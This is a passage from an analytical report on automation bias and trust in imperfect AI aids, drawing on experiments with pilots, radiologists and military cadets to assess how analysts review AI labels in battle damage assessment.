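So far "trust" has sometimes meant an answer on a questionnaire and sometimes a decision to accept advice. The two can differ, as a recent experiment with Army pilots shows. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested 17 active-duty aviators with an average of nearly 2,200 flight hours. In each of four trials lasting about five minutes, the pilots had to track a target, manage resources, monitor systems and handle communications at the same time. They could hand any task to automation whenever they chose, and a prompt suggested doing so when their performance slipped. The automation was 70 per cent reliable in two trials and 90 per cent reliable in the other two.

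The aviators filled in one questionnaire about their general willingness to trust automation and another, after each trial, about the system they had just used. Those who were more willing to trust automation in general also rated the system higher. Neither score predicted how much they used it, and they engaged the automation about as often when it was 70 per cent reliable as when it was 90 per cent reliable.

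The type of task did matter. The aviators handed over resource management in 59 of 68 cases and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when they felt busy, with an average workload rating of 20.8 when they followed one and 15.9 when they did not.

With only 17 people, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so the study could have missed a moderate link between trust and use. Five minutes is also a short time to discover that a system is right 70 per cent of the time rather than 90. The finding is best read as a failure to detect a link, not as proof that none exists.

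In the early 1990s, the psychologists John Lee and Neville Moray had participants run a simulated orange juice plant in which a pump sometimes failed. According to Spain, stated trust fell in proportion to the size of the fault and took time to recover after severe ones. However, Dzindolet and colleagues pointed out in 2001 that participants rarely switched between manual and automatic control during a session, even after failures. Lee and Moray could predict the choice of control better from the difference between a person's trust in the automation and their confidence in doing the job by hand than from trust alone.

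Survey ratings of how much analysts trust BDA software are therefore a poor guide to how they review its labels, and workload may be a better one. If reviewers resemble the aviators, those with 300 labels to check by noon will accept a larger share than those with 50, even if both groups have the same opinion of the software. Managers could instead look at whether reviewers open the older image, how long they spend on it and how often they change a label. Even then, a low rate of changes could mean either that reviewers are careless or that the software is good.

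### How far a label should move the analyst

Bayes' rule provides a standard for judging whether somebody relies on software too much or too little. Suppose an analyst has studied the images of the bombed shelter, considered how often such strikes succeed, and put the chance that the shelter is destroyed at 30 per cent. The software then labels it "destroyed". As in the earlier example of 1,000 targets, it gives that label to 90 per cent of destroyed targets and to 15 per cent of the others.

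The label is therefore 0.90/0.15 = 6 times as likely to appear on a destroyed shelter as on a surviving one. This number is the *likelihood ratio*. Bayes' rule multiplies it by the odds the analyst started with:

odds after the label = odds before the label × likelihood ratio

The starting odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 6 gives odds of 2.57 to 1, which is a probability of 2.57/3.57, or 72 per cent. The analyst should now think the shelter is probably destroyed, with a 28 per cent chance that it survived. If a surviving fighter would cause ten times the loss of a restrike, 28 per cent is still well above the 10 per cent threshold for striking again. If it would cause only twice the loss, the threshold is 50 per cent and the commander should move on.

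An analyst who stays at 30 per cent is ignoring useful evidence, and one who jumps to near certainty is giving it too much weight. Copying the software's score would also be a mistake. In the 1,000-target example, a "destroyed" label was right 93 per cent of the time, partly because 70 per cent of the targets had been destroyed. The analyst has already considered both the success rate of such strikes and what is visible on this roof, and adopting the 93 per cent would mean ignoring what is visible on the roof.

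The same rule can be used to check how much the students at Fort Sill relied on the detectors. If the contrast detector's errors were evenly divided between false alarms and misses, "present" from a detector that is right 60 per cent of the time has a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.40, or 1.5. For one that is right 90 per cent of the time, the ratio is 9. Someone who starts at 50 per cent should move to 60 per cent in the first case and 90 per cent in the second. People who rely equally on both detectors therefore rely too much or too little on at least one of them.

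All of this assumes that the analyst and the software err independently. That is, among destroyed shelters, and separately among surviving ones, the software's label must be unrelated to how the shelter looked to the analyst. This is a strong assumption when both judgements are based on the same image.

Suppose the sun is low and one surviving shelter in ten has a shadow on its roof that looks like a hole. The software labels 78 per cent of these shadowed survivors "destroyed", but only 8 per cent of the other survivors. It still wrongly labels 15 per cent of all surviving shelters "destroyed", so its published accuracy is unchanged. Assume also that it correctly labels 90 per cent of destroyed shelters, with or without a dark patch on the roof.

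The analyst sees a dark patch and can't tell whether it is a hole, and the analyst's 30 per cent estimate is already partly based on that patch. On roofs with a dark patch, the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.78, or about 1.15, so the label should raise the estimate only from 30 to 33 per cent. Anyone who multiplies the odds by 6 counts the patch twice, because it contributed to both the analyst's estimate and the software's label.

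Smoke can cause the opposite error by hiding damage from both the analyst and the software. Normally a "not destroyed" label has a likelihood ratio of 0.10/0.85, which would lower the analyst's estimate of the probability that a shelter is destroyed from 30 per cent to about 5. Suppose that under smoke the software gives this label to 70 per cent of destroyed shelters and 90 per cent of surviving ones. The ratio is then 0.70/0.90, and the analyst should lower the estimate only to 25 per cent.

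| Case, starting from 30% sure that the shelter is destroyed | If errors were independent | With the shared problem |
|---|---|---|
| Dark patch on the roof, label "destroyed" | 72% | 33% |
| Smoke over the roof, label "not destroyed" | 5% | 25% |

In the shadow case, the correction can reverse the decision. At the 50 per cent threshold, a 28 per cent chance of survival supports moving on, while a 67 per cent chance supports another strike. In both cases, though, the analyst sees a mark on the roof that looks suspicious, and the software appears to agree. That agreement feels like confirmation whether or not the software's judgement adds anything.

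Analysts won't know these ratios for every kind of roof, and they don't need to do the calculation for each label. In practice, they can ask what the software could have detected that they did not. If the label draws on a radar image and the analyst has studied only a photograph, a shadow in the photograph can't have misled the software. Both judgements could still be wrong, since a bomb that bursts inside an intact arch may leave little trace for either sensor, but their agreement is stronger evidence than it would be if both came from the same image.

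### A study that would settle it for BDA

No public experiment seems to combine serving damage analysts, damage labels and reliable knowledge of what had happened to each target. The Israeli study used real analysts, but their task was to find targets, and they received accurate figures for the aid's reliability. The student experiments show how people react to an aid's errors when they learn about them promptly.

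A useful study would need images of targets that somebody later inspected, since a test against other people's readings of the same images would count shared errors as correct answers. A military force could produce some of these images by striking old shelters on a bombing range and sending engineers inside afterwards. The set should include visible damage, damage that the images do not show, and cases where shadow or smoke is likely to mislead both the analyst and the software. Questions about physical damage should be separate from questions about functional damage.

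Half the analysts would give their own probability before seeing the label and again afterwards, and the researchers would compare the change with the one Bayes' rule implies. The other half would see the label immediately, as reviewers probably do in practice, because asking for a judgement first could change how people use the software. The researchers would also vary the sensor and whether the screen shows a confidence score. They should collect trust questionnaires too, but mainly to test whether the answers predict anything.

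The study would have to be fairly large. If 40 analysts each reviewed 300 labels and one label in ten was wrong, they would review wrong labels 1,200 times. Two orders, two sensors and two kinds of screen make eight combinations, each with 150 of those reviews, enough to estimate the share of errors caught to within about eight percentage points, before allowing for differences between analysts. The researchers would also need to count how often analysts overturned correct labels, because a group that rejected every label would catch every error.

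## Do reviewers catch the machine's errors?

People who work with an imperfect aid often miss things they would have noticed alone, yet they still do better on average than people without the aid. A reviewer and the software can therefore score well together even if the reviewer adds almost nothing. To judge its reviewers, a force needs to know how many wrong labels and how many right ones they overturn. Nobody seems to have published either figure for BDA. The nearest evidence comes from laboratory studies of students and from studies of radiologists, who also interpret images.

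### Why a visible error gets through

An analyst working without the software would probably notice tow marks leading out of the bombed shelter, but a reviewer who sees "destroyed" on the screen may overlook them. The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in 2010 that people who trust an aid too much, knowingly or not, stop giving the raw evidence their full attention. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) summarises the conditions that make this worse, including a heavy workload, little time, an aid that recommends an action instead of supporting the analysis, and no sign of how confident the aid is in each case.

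A reviewer with only one task can make the same mistake. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in single-task work, such as looking for cancer in scans.

People can also look at something without noticing it. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83 per cent of the radiologists missed it.

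Other reviewers see the contrary evidence but follow the machine anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues call this strong automation bias, and use "weak" for following the machine without consulting the evidence. They cite a 1992 simulation of an engine fire in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine, and 75 per cent did so. With a traditional checklist, 25 per cent made the same mistake, so some of the pilots with the automated checklist would probably have erred anyway. Alberdi (2009) warns that the term "over-reliance" can mislead because people miss things for several reasons, and training or new procedures do not address them all.

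Rare errors are harder to find. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor who studies how people search images, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that readers miss a larger share of cancers as cancer becomes less common. He supposed that about 0.4 per cent of people screened for breast cancer have it. Even if software removed half of the exams, the rate among the rest would reach only 0.8 per cent. In the 1,000-target example, 6.7 per cent of the "destroyed" labels are wrong. If better software cut that to 1 per cent, fewer errors would reach the reviewer, who would probably catch a smaller share of them.

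The reviewer also starts from the software's answer, which makes agreement more likely. Over time, reviewers may lose the skill they need. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". It builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operator gets for the moment it fails. It is a position paper, mostly about software agents that carry out long tasks, so it shows that the worry is reasonable but not how fast an image analyst's skill would fade. Most of the experiments below don't show this either, because they compare performance over one or two sessions.

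### Ability and readiness

Signal detection theory distinguishes between a reviewer's *ability* to tell wrong labels from right ones and their *readiness* to overturn a label. In this model, every label arouses some degree of suspicion, and the reviewer overturns those that exceed a threshold. Wrong labels arouse more suspicion on average, but some right labels look odd and some wrong ones look fine. Ability is the difference between the average suspicion aroused by wrong labels and by right ones, and readiness depends on where the reviewer sets the threshold.

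If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, two percentages are enough to calculate *d′*, the measure of ability from the Israeli radar study:

d′ = z(share of wrong labels overturned) − z(share of right labels overturned)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, 50 per cent becomes 0 and 16 per cent becomes about −1.

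In the earlier example, the software called 675 targets "destroyed", of which 630 were destroyed and 45 were not. A reviewer who overturns 40 per cent of the wrong labels removes 18 errors. If the same reviewer also overturns 3 per cent of the right labels, that adds about 19 errors, so the review raises the number of wrong labels from 45 to about 46.

This reviewer is fairly good at telling wrong labels from right ones. Their *d′* is −0.25 − (−1.88), or 1.63, and they are 13 times as likely to overturn a wrong label as a right one. But right labels outnumber wrong ones by 14 to 1, so the reviewer would improve accuracy only if they were more than 14 times as likely to overturn a wrong label as a right one.

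The table shows what happens when only the reviewer's readiness changes and their ability stays the same. The last two columns give the total loss, where *M* is the loss from leaving a working target alone and *R*, the loss from a restrike, counts as 1. As before, a restrike always works, and here every overturned label leads to one.

| Share of wrong labels caught | Errors removed | Errors added | Wrong labels afterwards | Loss if *M* is 10 times *R* | Loss if *M* is twice *R* |
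|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 45 | 450 | 90 |
| 20% | 9 | 4 | 40 | 373 | 85 |
| 40% | 18 | 19 | 46 | 307 | 91 |
| 80% | 36 | 136 | 145 | 262 | 190 |

The reviewer who catches 20 per cent of the errors produces the most accurate report, while the one who catches 80 per cent more than triples the number of wrong labels but gives the commander the smallest loss if surviving targets are very dangerous. A review can therefore be worth having even if it leaves accuracy unchanged, and one that improves accuracy may not be the best available. Reviewers can't know how readily to overturn a label unless somebody tells them how much harm each kind of error does. An overturned label could also lead to another satellite pass before anyone orders a restrike, which would reduce the harm of overturning a correct label.

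Faded skill and poor images cause missed errors by reducing ability. A suggested answer may do so mainly by reducing readiness, as the stated reliability of the aid did with the Israeli radar analysts. The mix of cases may also affect readiness. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the possibility that radiologists change their threshold without realising it when their list has an unusually high share of cancers. A BDA reviewer's queue of exceptions would be a list of this kind.

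### Students with imperfect aids

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA from the late 1990s, describes an experiment with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map. Half had an aid that announced each event and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right.

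The aid was silent on six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it was silent on, while those without it missed only 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one person followed none.

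High trust does not seem to explain this over-reliance. The students thought the aid was about 82 per cent reliable, when the true figure was 94 per cent.

The students with the aid also did better overall, handling 88.67 of the 100 events correctly, against 83.68 for those without it. They got about 11 more events right than the others on the 88 where the aid was correct, and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it was silent or wrong. If they had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, their advantage would have disappeared once the aid failed on about one event in five.

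The design of the aid also affects how many errors people catch. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues had 56 students search a room for one of 48 objects built from toy bricks. The students studied a picture of the object for five seconds, then looked for it through a headset that overlaid images on the room. Sometimes the headset showed an arrow pointing at the object, sometimes a small map, and sometimes a picture of the object that stayed in view. For half the students, the cue was wrong on 17 per cent of trials. On those trials the object was missing, the cue indicated a similar one, and the correct response was to report the object missing.

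| | Cue right | Cue wrong | Average over all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89% | 13% | 76% |
| Picture | 80% | 43% | 74% |

Without a cue, the students were right 65 per cent of the time. The arrow made them fastest and most accurate when it was right, but they hardly ever caught its errors. The picture made them slower than having no cue. Warden and colleagues suggest that students with the picture compared carefully, while those with the arrow had to compare the object with a fading memory. In BDA, a box labelled "destroyed" around the shelter is closer to the arrow, and a pre-strike image beside it is closer to the picture. Average accuracy with the two cues, calculated here from ten right cues and two wrong ones, differs by only about two points, so a developer who tested overall accuracy would probably choose the arrow.

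*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, analysed data from 16 people, mostly MIT students, who matched missiles to missions and could ask the computer for a plan. In one version of the task, they had five minutes. In the other, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, which left them a minute and a half to plan again. The odds of asking the computer for help were twice as high in the hurried version, and the quality of the plans did not change significantly.

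This was probably a sensible use of the aid. The computer's plans were seldom the best possible, but they always met the fixed requirements, so there were no serious errors to catch. The best score under pressure came from a participant who accepted the computer's plan and then changed a pair of missiles. Several others realised afterwards that they should have used the aid but had felt too rushed to think of it. The experiment supports the idea that people rely on software more when time is short. It can't show whether a BDA reviewer with 300 labels due by noon would catch fewer wrong ones, although a reviewer who relies more on the software probably would.

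### Radiologists with wrong advice

Unlike students, who have little at stake and no expertise in the task, radiologists are experts with a stake in the result. Researchers have also tested them more thoroughly than any other group of expert image readers.

In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to use a standard scale to rate how suspicious each of 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had made. The first ten of these ratings were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

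| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Average over the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. The drop is very large, but it does not show how many errors the suggestions caused, because every reading came with a suggestion. The right suggestions may have raised the first column as much as the wrong ones lowered the second. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, adds that the radiologists were responding to simulated advice and that the results do not transfer directly to practice. A product that was wrong 30 per cent of the time might also lose its users' confidence within a few weeks.

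*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) includes the unaided comparison that the earlier study lacked. It tested ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers first judged the mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they used a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas, while cameras tracked their eyes. The AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases in the final analysis, missing 14 cancers and raising 14 false alarms.

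AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers' median sensitivity on cancers the AI missed fell from 71 per cent when they worked alone to 39 per cent when they used the AI. But they correctly cleared more of the healthy cases that the AI wrongly flagged, 39 per cent with the AI compared with 21 per cent without it. The researchers conclude that people can dismiss false alarms, and that vendors should concentrate on reducing misses.

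In signal detection terms, some of the change could also come from readers becoming less ready to report cancer in general, since they reported fewer cancers in the second round in both kinds of case. The AI's scores may have contributed. In one healthy case, the AI marked three areas, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 per cent. Six of the ten readers wrongly suspected cancer when working alone, but only two did with the AI. They may have taken the low scores as reassurance, which was correct here but would be a mistake if the AI gave a cancer too low a score.

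In the eye-tracking data for the missed cancers, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second with the AI and 0.47 times without it, and each fixation was about 4 per cent shorter with the AI. These changes look small beside a 32-point fall in sensitivity. Some readers probably looked at the cancer, saw that the AI had not marked it, and dismissed it.

Other studies have found widely varying rates of deference to AI errors. In Milan, researchers gave radiologists deliberately wrong AI recommendations, and the radiologists followed them about a third of the time, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*. *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, published in 2026, found that readers went along with 70 per cent of the AI's misses and 76 per cent of its false alarms.

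Experience may explain some of the difference. A small 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested nine readers on 20 brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable when working alone, but only 7 of 30 when the AI had raised a false alarm. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. That fits the 2023 results, though the NHS readers were also very experienced and still missed cancers that the AI had left unmarked.

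If the Milan and ultrasound readers are any guide, a BDA reviewer might catch between a quarter and two-thirds of the wrong labels. With 14 right labels for every wrong one, a reviewer who catches a quarter has to leave at least 98.2 per cent of the right labels unchanged to improve accuracy. One who catches two-thirds has to leave about 95.2 per cent unchanged. Most of these studies concentrate on how often people follow wrong advice, but the calculation also requires how often they reject right advice.

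### Whether the pair beats the better of the two

A fair test compares the person and software working together against whichever does better alone. Reports of "improvement with AI" usually compare the pair only with the person working alone. In the table, "aid alone" is the score a person would get by always copying the software's answer.

| Experiment | Person alone | Aid alone | Both together |
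|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, simulated flight | 84% | 88% | 89% |
| Warden and colleagues, arrow cue | 65% | 83% | 76% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced | No unaided readings | 70% | 62% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced | No unaided readings | 70% | 71% |

Two of the pairs beat the aid by about a point, and the other two did worse. Skitka's result is the most frustrating. The unaided students caught nearly all of the 12 events on which the aid was silent or wrong. If the aided students had done as well on those events and followed every correct prompt, they would have scored almost 100, but they achieved very little of that possible gain.

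These four results do not establish whether trained reviewers working with real products would catch the machine's errors. *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation* found that the area under the curve rose from 68.9 per cent to 90.0 with the AI, while reading time fell by 17 seconds an image. The AI disagreed with the reference answer in only 12 per cent of cases, so readers could gain a lot by following it even though they accepted most of its errors. Agreement between readers also rose from 26 per cent to 72. A headquarters might take such frequent agreement between two BDA reviewers as confirmation, even though both had started from the same AI label.

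Less experienced mammogram readers seem to gain most from AI. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a 2025 study in Singapore, found that AI raised the sensitivity of senior trainees from 55.4 to 64.1 per cent and that of junior trainees from 56.9 to 61.6 per cent. Consultants' sensitivity rose from 68.5 to 70.5 per cent, which was not statistically significant. The people who gain most from an aid may therefore be the least able to tell when it is wrong.

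There is also good evidence that experts can correct software. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested radiologists on X-rays of children with brittle bone disease. At least five of the radiologists disagreed with the AI in 86 instances and were right in 76. This record is impressive, but it leaves out the errors that most of the group accepted. A BDA label may also get one reviewer instead of five.

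*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* is the study closest to reviewing somebody else's assessment. In double reading, two readers judge each mammogram. The study compared what second readers did after a first reading by the AI and after one by a person. When the first reading was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the correct final decision if the AI had made it, which counts against the idea that people always defer to machines. But final accuracy was lower with the AI reading first, at 80.8 per cent, than with a person reading first, at 85.0 per cent. At the threshold the researchers had chosen, the AI raised more false alarms than people did, and the second readers could not correct all of them.

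Large screening programmes have had better results with a different arrangement. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, which the same paper summarises, AI replaced one of two radiologists and gave a separate opinion, and people settled disagreements between the two readings. The programme found about as many cancers as before, and the number of cases needing arbitration rose by 38 per cent. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites further large trials, including MASAI, as evidence that AI can cut radiologists' workload by up to 44 per cent in some settings without a meaningful loss of detection. A BDA reviewer who approves or corrects a label on the screen may never form a separate opinion, so ScreenTrustCAD is only weak evidence for that kind of review.

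### How far a mammogram resembles a bombed shelter

Mammogram readers and battle damage analysts are both trained to examine grainy images for signs of something they cannot see directly, often by comparing them with earlier images, and to sort them into a few ordered classes. Both fields have too few experts for the number of images. In both, the correct answer may not be known until much later. The 2026 mammography study, for example, confirmed at least one healthy case by following the patient for three years. The reasons mammogram readers miss the machine's errors should therefore apply reasonably well to damage analysts.

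The error rates from the radiology experiments probably will not carry over to battle damage assessment (BDA). Cancer is rare in screening, while most of the targets on a strike list may really be destroyed. The tasks also differ, because a screening reader mainly has to notice a small abnormality that the AI left unmarked, whereas a BDA reviewer mainly has to doubt an explicit label on a target whose position is already known. BDA review is closer to the 2023 experiment, in which the radiologists saw a finished rating, than to the 2026 one, in which the AI marked areas or left them blank.

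Radiologists also have advantages that damage analysts lack. Mammograms follow a standard procedure, while satellites photograph shelters from different angles and in different light. Many radiologists eventually learn from biopsies and later scans whether they were right. Damage analysts also have to contend with deception, since an air force may paint a false hole on a roof or tow its fighters out only at night. Radiology software is generally trained on the kind of image it will judge, while the main public training set for damage software comes from natural disasters. Damage analysts might therefore face more software errors than radiologists do, with less opportunity to learn what those errors look like.

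The median reading time in the 2026 study was 25 to 34 seconds a case, depending on how many areas the AI had marked. A BDA reviewer with two minutes has the advantage of being able to look longer, though nobody has shown that reviewers would spend the extra time on the images.

### A test with planted errors

A force could measure how often its reviewers catch errors by giving them labels it knows are wrong. It could use the same inspected targets as the trust study proposed earlier. Random errors would probably be too easy to spot, so the wrong labels should copy the software's real mistakes, such as calling a shelter destroyed because of rubble next door.

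One group of analysts would judge the images without labels, and a second would review the machine's labels. The unaided group is essential for separating the label's effect from the difficulty of the images. If unaided analysts recognised 70 per cent of the mislabelled survivors and the reviewers only 40 per cent, the label would have lowered recognition by 30 percentage points, and the critics of review would have strong evidence. If both groups recognised 40 per cent, the images would be the problem, and more vigilance would help little.

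The planted errors should also appear at realistic rates. If 40 reviewers each checked 300 labels and one label in 15 were wrong, they would see wrong labels 800 times in total, enough to estimate the catch rate to within about three and a half percentage points. If one label in 100 were wrong, they would see only 120, and the margin would grow to about nine points. Both figures ignore differences between reviewers, which would widen the margins. At two minutes a label, each reviewer would need ten hours, spread over at least two days.

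The share of correct labels that reviewers wrongly overturn would be much easier to measure. If one label in 15 is wrong, the group would see correct labels 11,200 times, enough to distinguish a rate of 2 per cent from one of 3 per cent. In the 675-label example, a reviewer who catches 40 per cent of the errors would make the damage report more accurate at the 2 per cent rate but less accurate at 3 per cent.

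## Do military training and experience change reliance?

A test with planted errors would show how well a force's reviewers perform now, but not whether training would improve their performance. The nearest evidence on training comes from tasks other than judging bomb damage, in which soldiers, pilots and cadets identified aircraft, chose between satellite images, or decided whether to shoot at a figure on a screen.

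### AI knowledge and changed answers

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from a few visible features whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

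They also scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, combining a short quiz with questions about familiarity and experience. They expected people with no background to distrust AI and people with a little to trust it too much, because beginners tend to overrate what they know. They expected people with a lot of background to fall in between. The results seemed to fit. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background, rose to a peak of 25 per cent, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most.

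The fall at the top is less certain than those figures suggest. If *B* is the background score, the published formula is:

log-odds of changing the answer = constant + 1.289*B* − 1.547*B*²

This curve peaks at a score of 0.42, but three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31, so it only rises over the range where most of them scored. The 16 per cent seems to be the formula's value at a perfect score of 1, which nobody reached. At the highest score anyone achieved, 0.86, the formula gives about 19 per cent, almost the same as at the lowest score. The raw averages do fall, but from a much earlier peak, at a score of about 0.2.

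Changing an answer to follow AI advice is not necessarily automation bias, because the advice may be right. A separate result is better evidence that knowledge helps. Among people who did badly during practice, about half of the changes prompted by AI corrected a mistake for those with little AI background, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with a lot.

Reliance also varied with skill at the task. People who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice about 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. The average practice score was 2.65 out of 5, barely better than guessing between two options. The next experiment gave reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently from the public, although Horowitz and Kahn had defended testing the public by arguing that there was no such reason.

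### Cadets and civilians on the same test

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited all 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed it for a little course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

The main analysis covers the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the correct answer against a guide to the aircraft's wings and tail. The harder rounds hid one of these features completely. They were probably closer to judging whether a bombed shelter still works, but participants could not check the advice, so nobody could say whether they should have rejected it.

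| Easier rounds with AI advice | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Followed wrong advice, adjusted, counting only trials where the advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| "Rejected" correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians by either measure. The adjusted figures allow for differences in age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI. Their 95 per cent confidence intervals, 15.0 to 21.3 for civilians and 4.4 to 12.1 for cadets, don't overlap.

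### What the percentages count

The 9.0 and 3.9 per cent are low partly because they include trials in which nobody could have followed wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only cases where the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals are too large for that. The 702 civilians each did five easier rounds, with AI advice in about 45 per cent of them, which should give about 1,580 trials with advice in total. That is almost exactly the number in the table. The same calculation for the cadets gives about 519.

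About half of those trials had wrong advice, so restricting the count to them roughly doubles the rates, to about 18 and 8 per cent. These rates still include participants whose wrong first answer matched the AI's advice, so they don't show how often people gave up a correct judgement. If first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as in practice, where civilians scored 52 per cent and cadets 77, civilians would have received wrong advice after about 414 correct answers and abandoned 35 per cent of them. Cadets would have abandoned 10 per cent of about 199. This estimate is rough, because in practice there was no time limit and nothing was hidden, but it suggests that the published rates understate the cadets' advantage.

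The figures for rejecting correct advice have a worse problem, because they probably include people who were right from the start, heard the AI agree, and kept their answer. If half the advice was right, civilians received about 796 pieces of correct advice and "rejected" 718 of them, or 90 per cent, and cadets "rejected" 89 per cent. It is hard to believe that people rejected correct advice that often. If the count does include people who agreed with the AI, a cadet who never made a mistake and never changed an answer would appear to reject correct advice in half of all trials.

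The similar rates of 45.1 and 44.4 per cent don't show that cadets were as likely as civilians to reject useful advice. Cadets were probably right more often at first, so their total would include more harmless cases, where they rejected advice they didn't need. Their rate of rejecting useful advice could therefore be lower, but the published totals can't confirm this because they don't separate people who needed the advice from people who didn't.

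### Whether training made the difference

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the cadets' results, though they acknowledge they can't prove it. West Point teaches every cadet about military technology and responsible use of AI. But the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to training or test the cadets before they had it, so the cadets could already have been different when they arrived.

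The most obvious alternative explanation is that the cadets were better at identifying aircraft, and so had less reason to take advice. Suppose a civilian who is right 52 per cent of the time calls an aircraft friendly, and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time calls it an enemy. If their errors are independent, the chance that it is an enemy is 68 per cent by Bayes' rule, so the civilian should switch. For a cadet who is right 77 per cent of the time, the chance is only 41 per cent, so the cadet should not.

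The gap remained after adjusting for practice scores, but five rounds are too few to measure skill well. If every civilian had the same ability, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, and the actual figure was 25. Because differences in these scores are mostly luck, adjusting for them removes only part of a real difference in skill.

AI knowledge is a weaker explanation than it first appears. The cadets had an average AI background score of 0.41, compared with 0.25 for the civilians, and Kahn and colleagues place the cadets further along the earlier curve towards good calibration. But on the fitted version of that curve, people change their answers most at almost exactly 0.41 (the two studies weight the score slightly differently, but this makes little difference). AI background also did not predict who followed wrong advice after the researchers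 adjusted for the other factors.

The civilians also answered in 2022, three years before the cadets, and AI chatbots became widely known in between. They came from nine countries, while the cadets attended one American academy. Men made up 43 per cent of the civilians and 72 per cent of the cadets, though the analysis adjusts for sex. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and those who did may have been more conscientious than the rest.

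One result does suggest that cadets weighed advice more carefully. They changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" and 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing. For the civilians, the figures were 11.7 and 11.4. Paying attention to testing is a good habit, although it could not help in this experiment, where a well-tested adviser was no more likely to be right. A BDA reviewer with the same habit would still need to ask whether the tests covered war damage. (These rates need some caution, because the paper's tables give much higher overall rates of changing answers than its text does.)

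The experiment also favoured people who ignored advice. Since the advice was right only about half the time, a cadet with 77 per cent accuracy did best by never changing an answer. Damage assessment software that is good enough to use should be right far more often, and the same reluctance to accept advice could then lead to needless restrikes. Cadets also committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a BDA reviewer may see the software's label first.

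Finally, the design could not measure omission errors, which are probably the bigger worry for reviewers who handle only exceptions.

### Pilots who preferred the human

Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. That claim depends on a narrow definition, because the 2007 experiment had already measured how an imperfect aid changed what expert radar analysts in the Israeli Air Force reported, and a French team had tested pilots' choices between human and AI advice.

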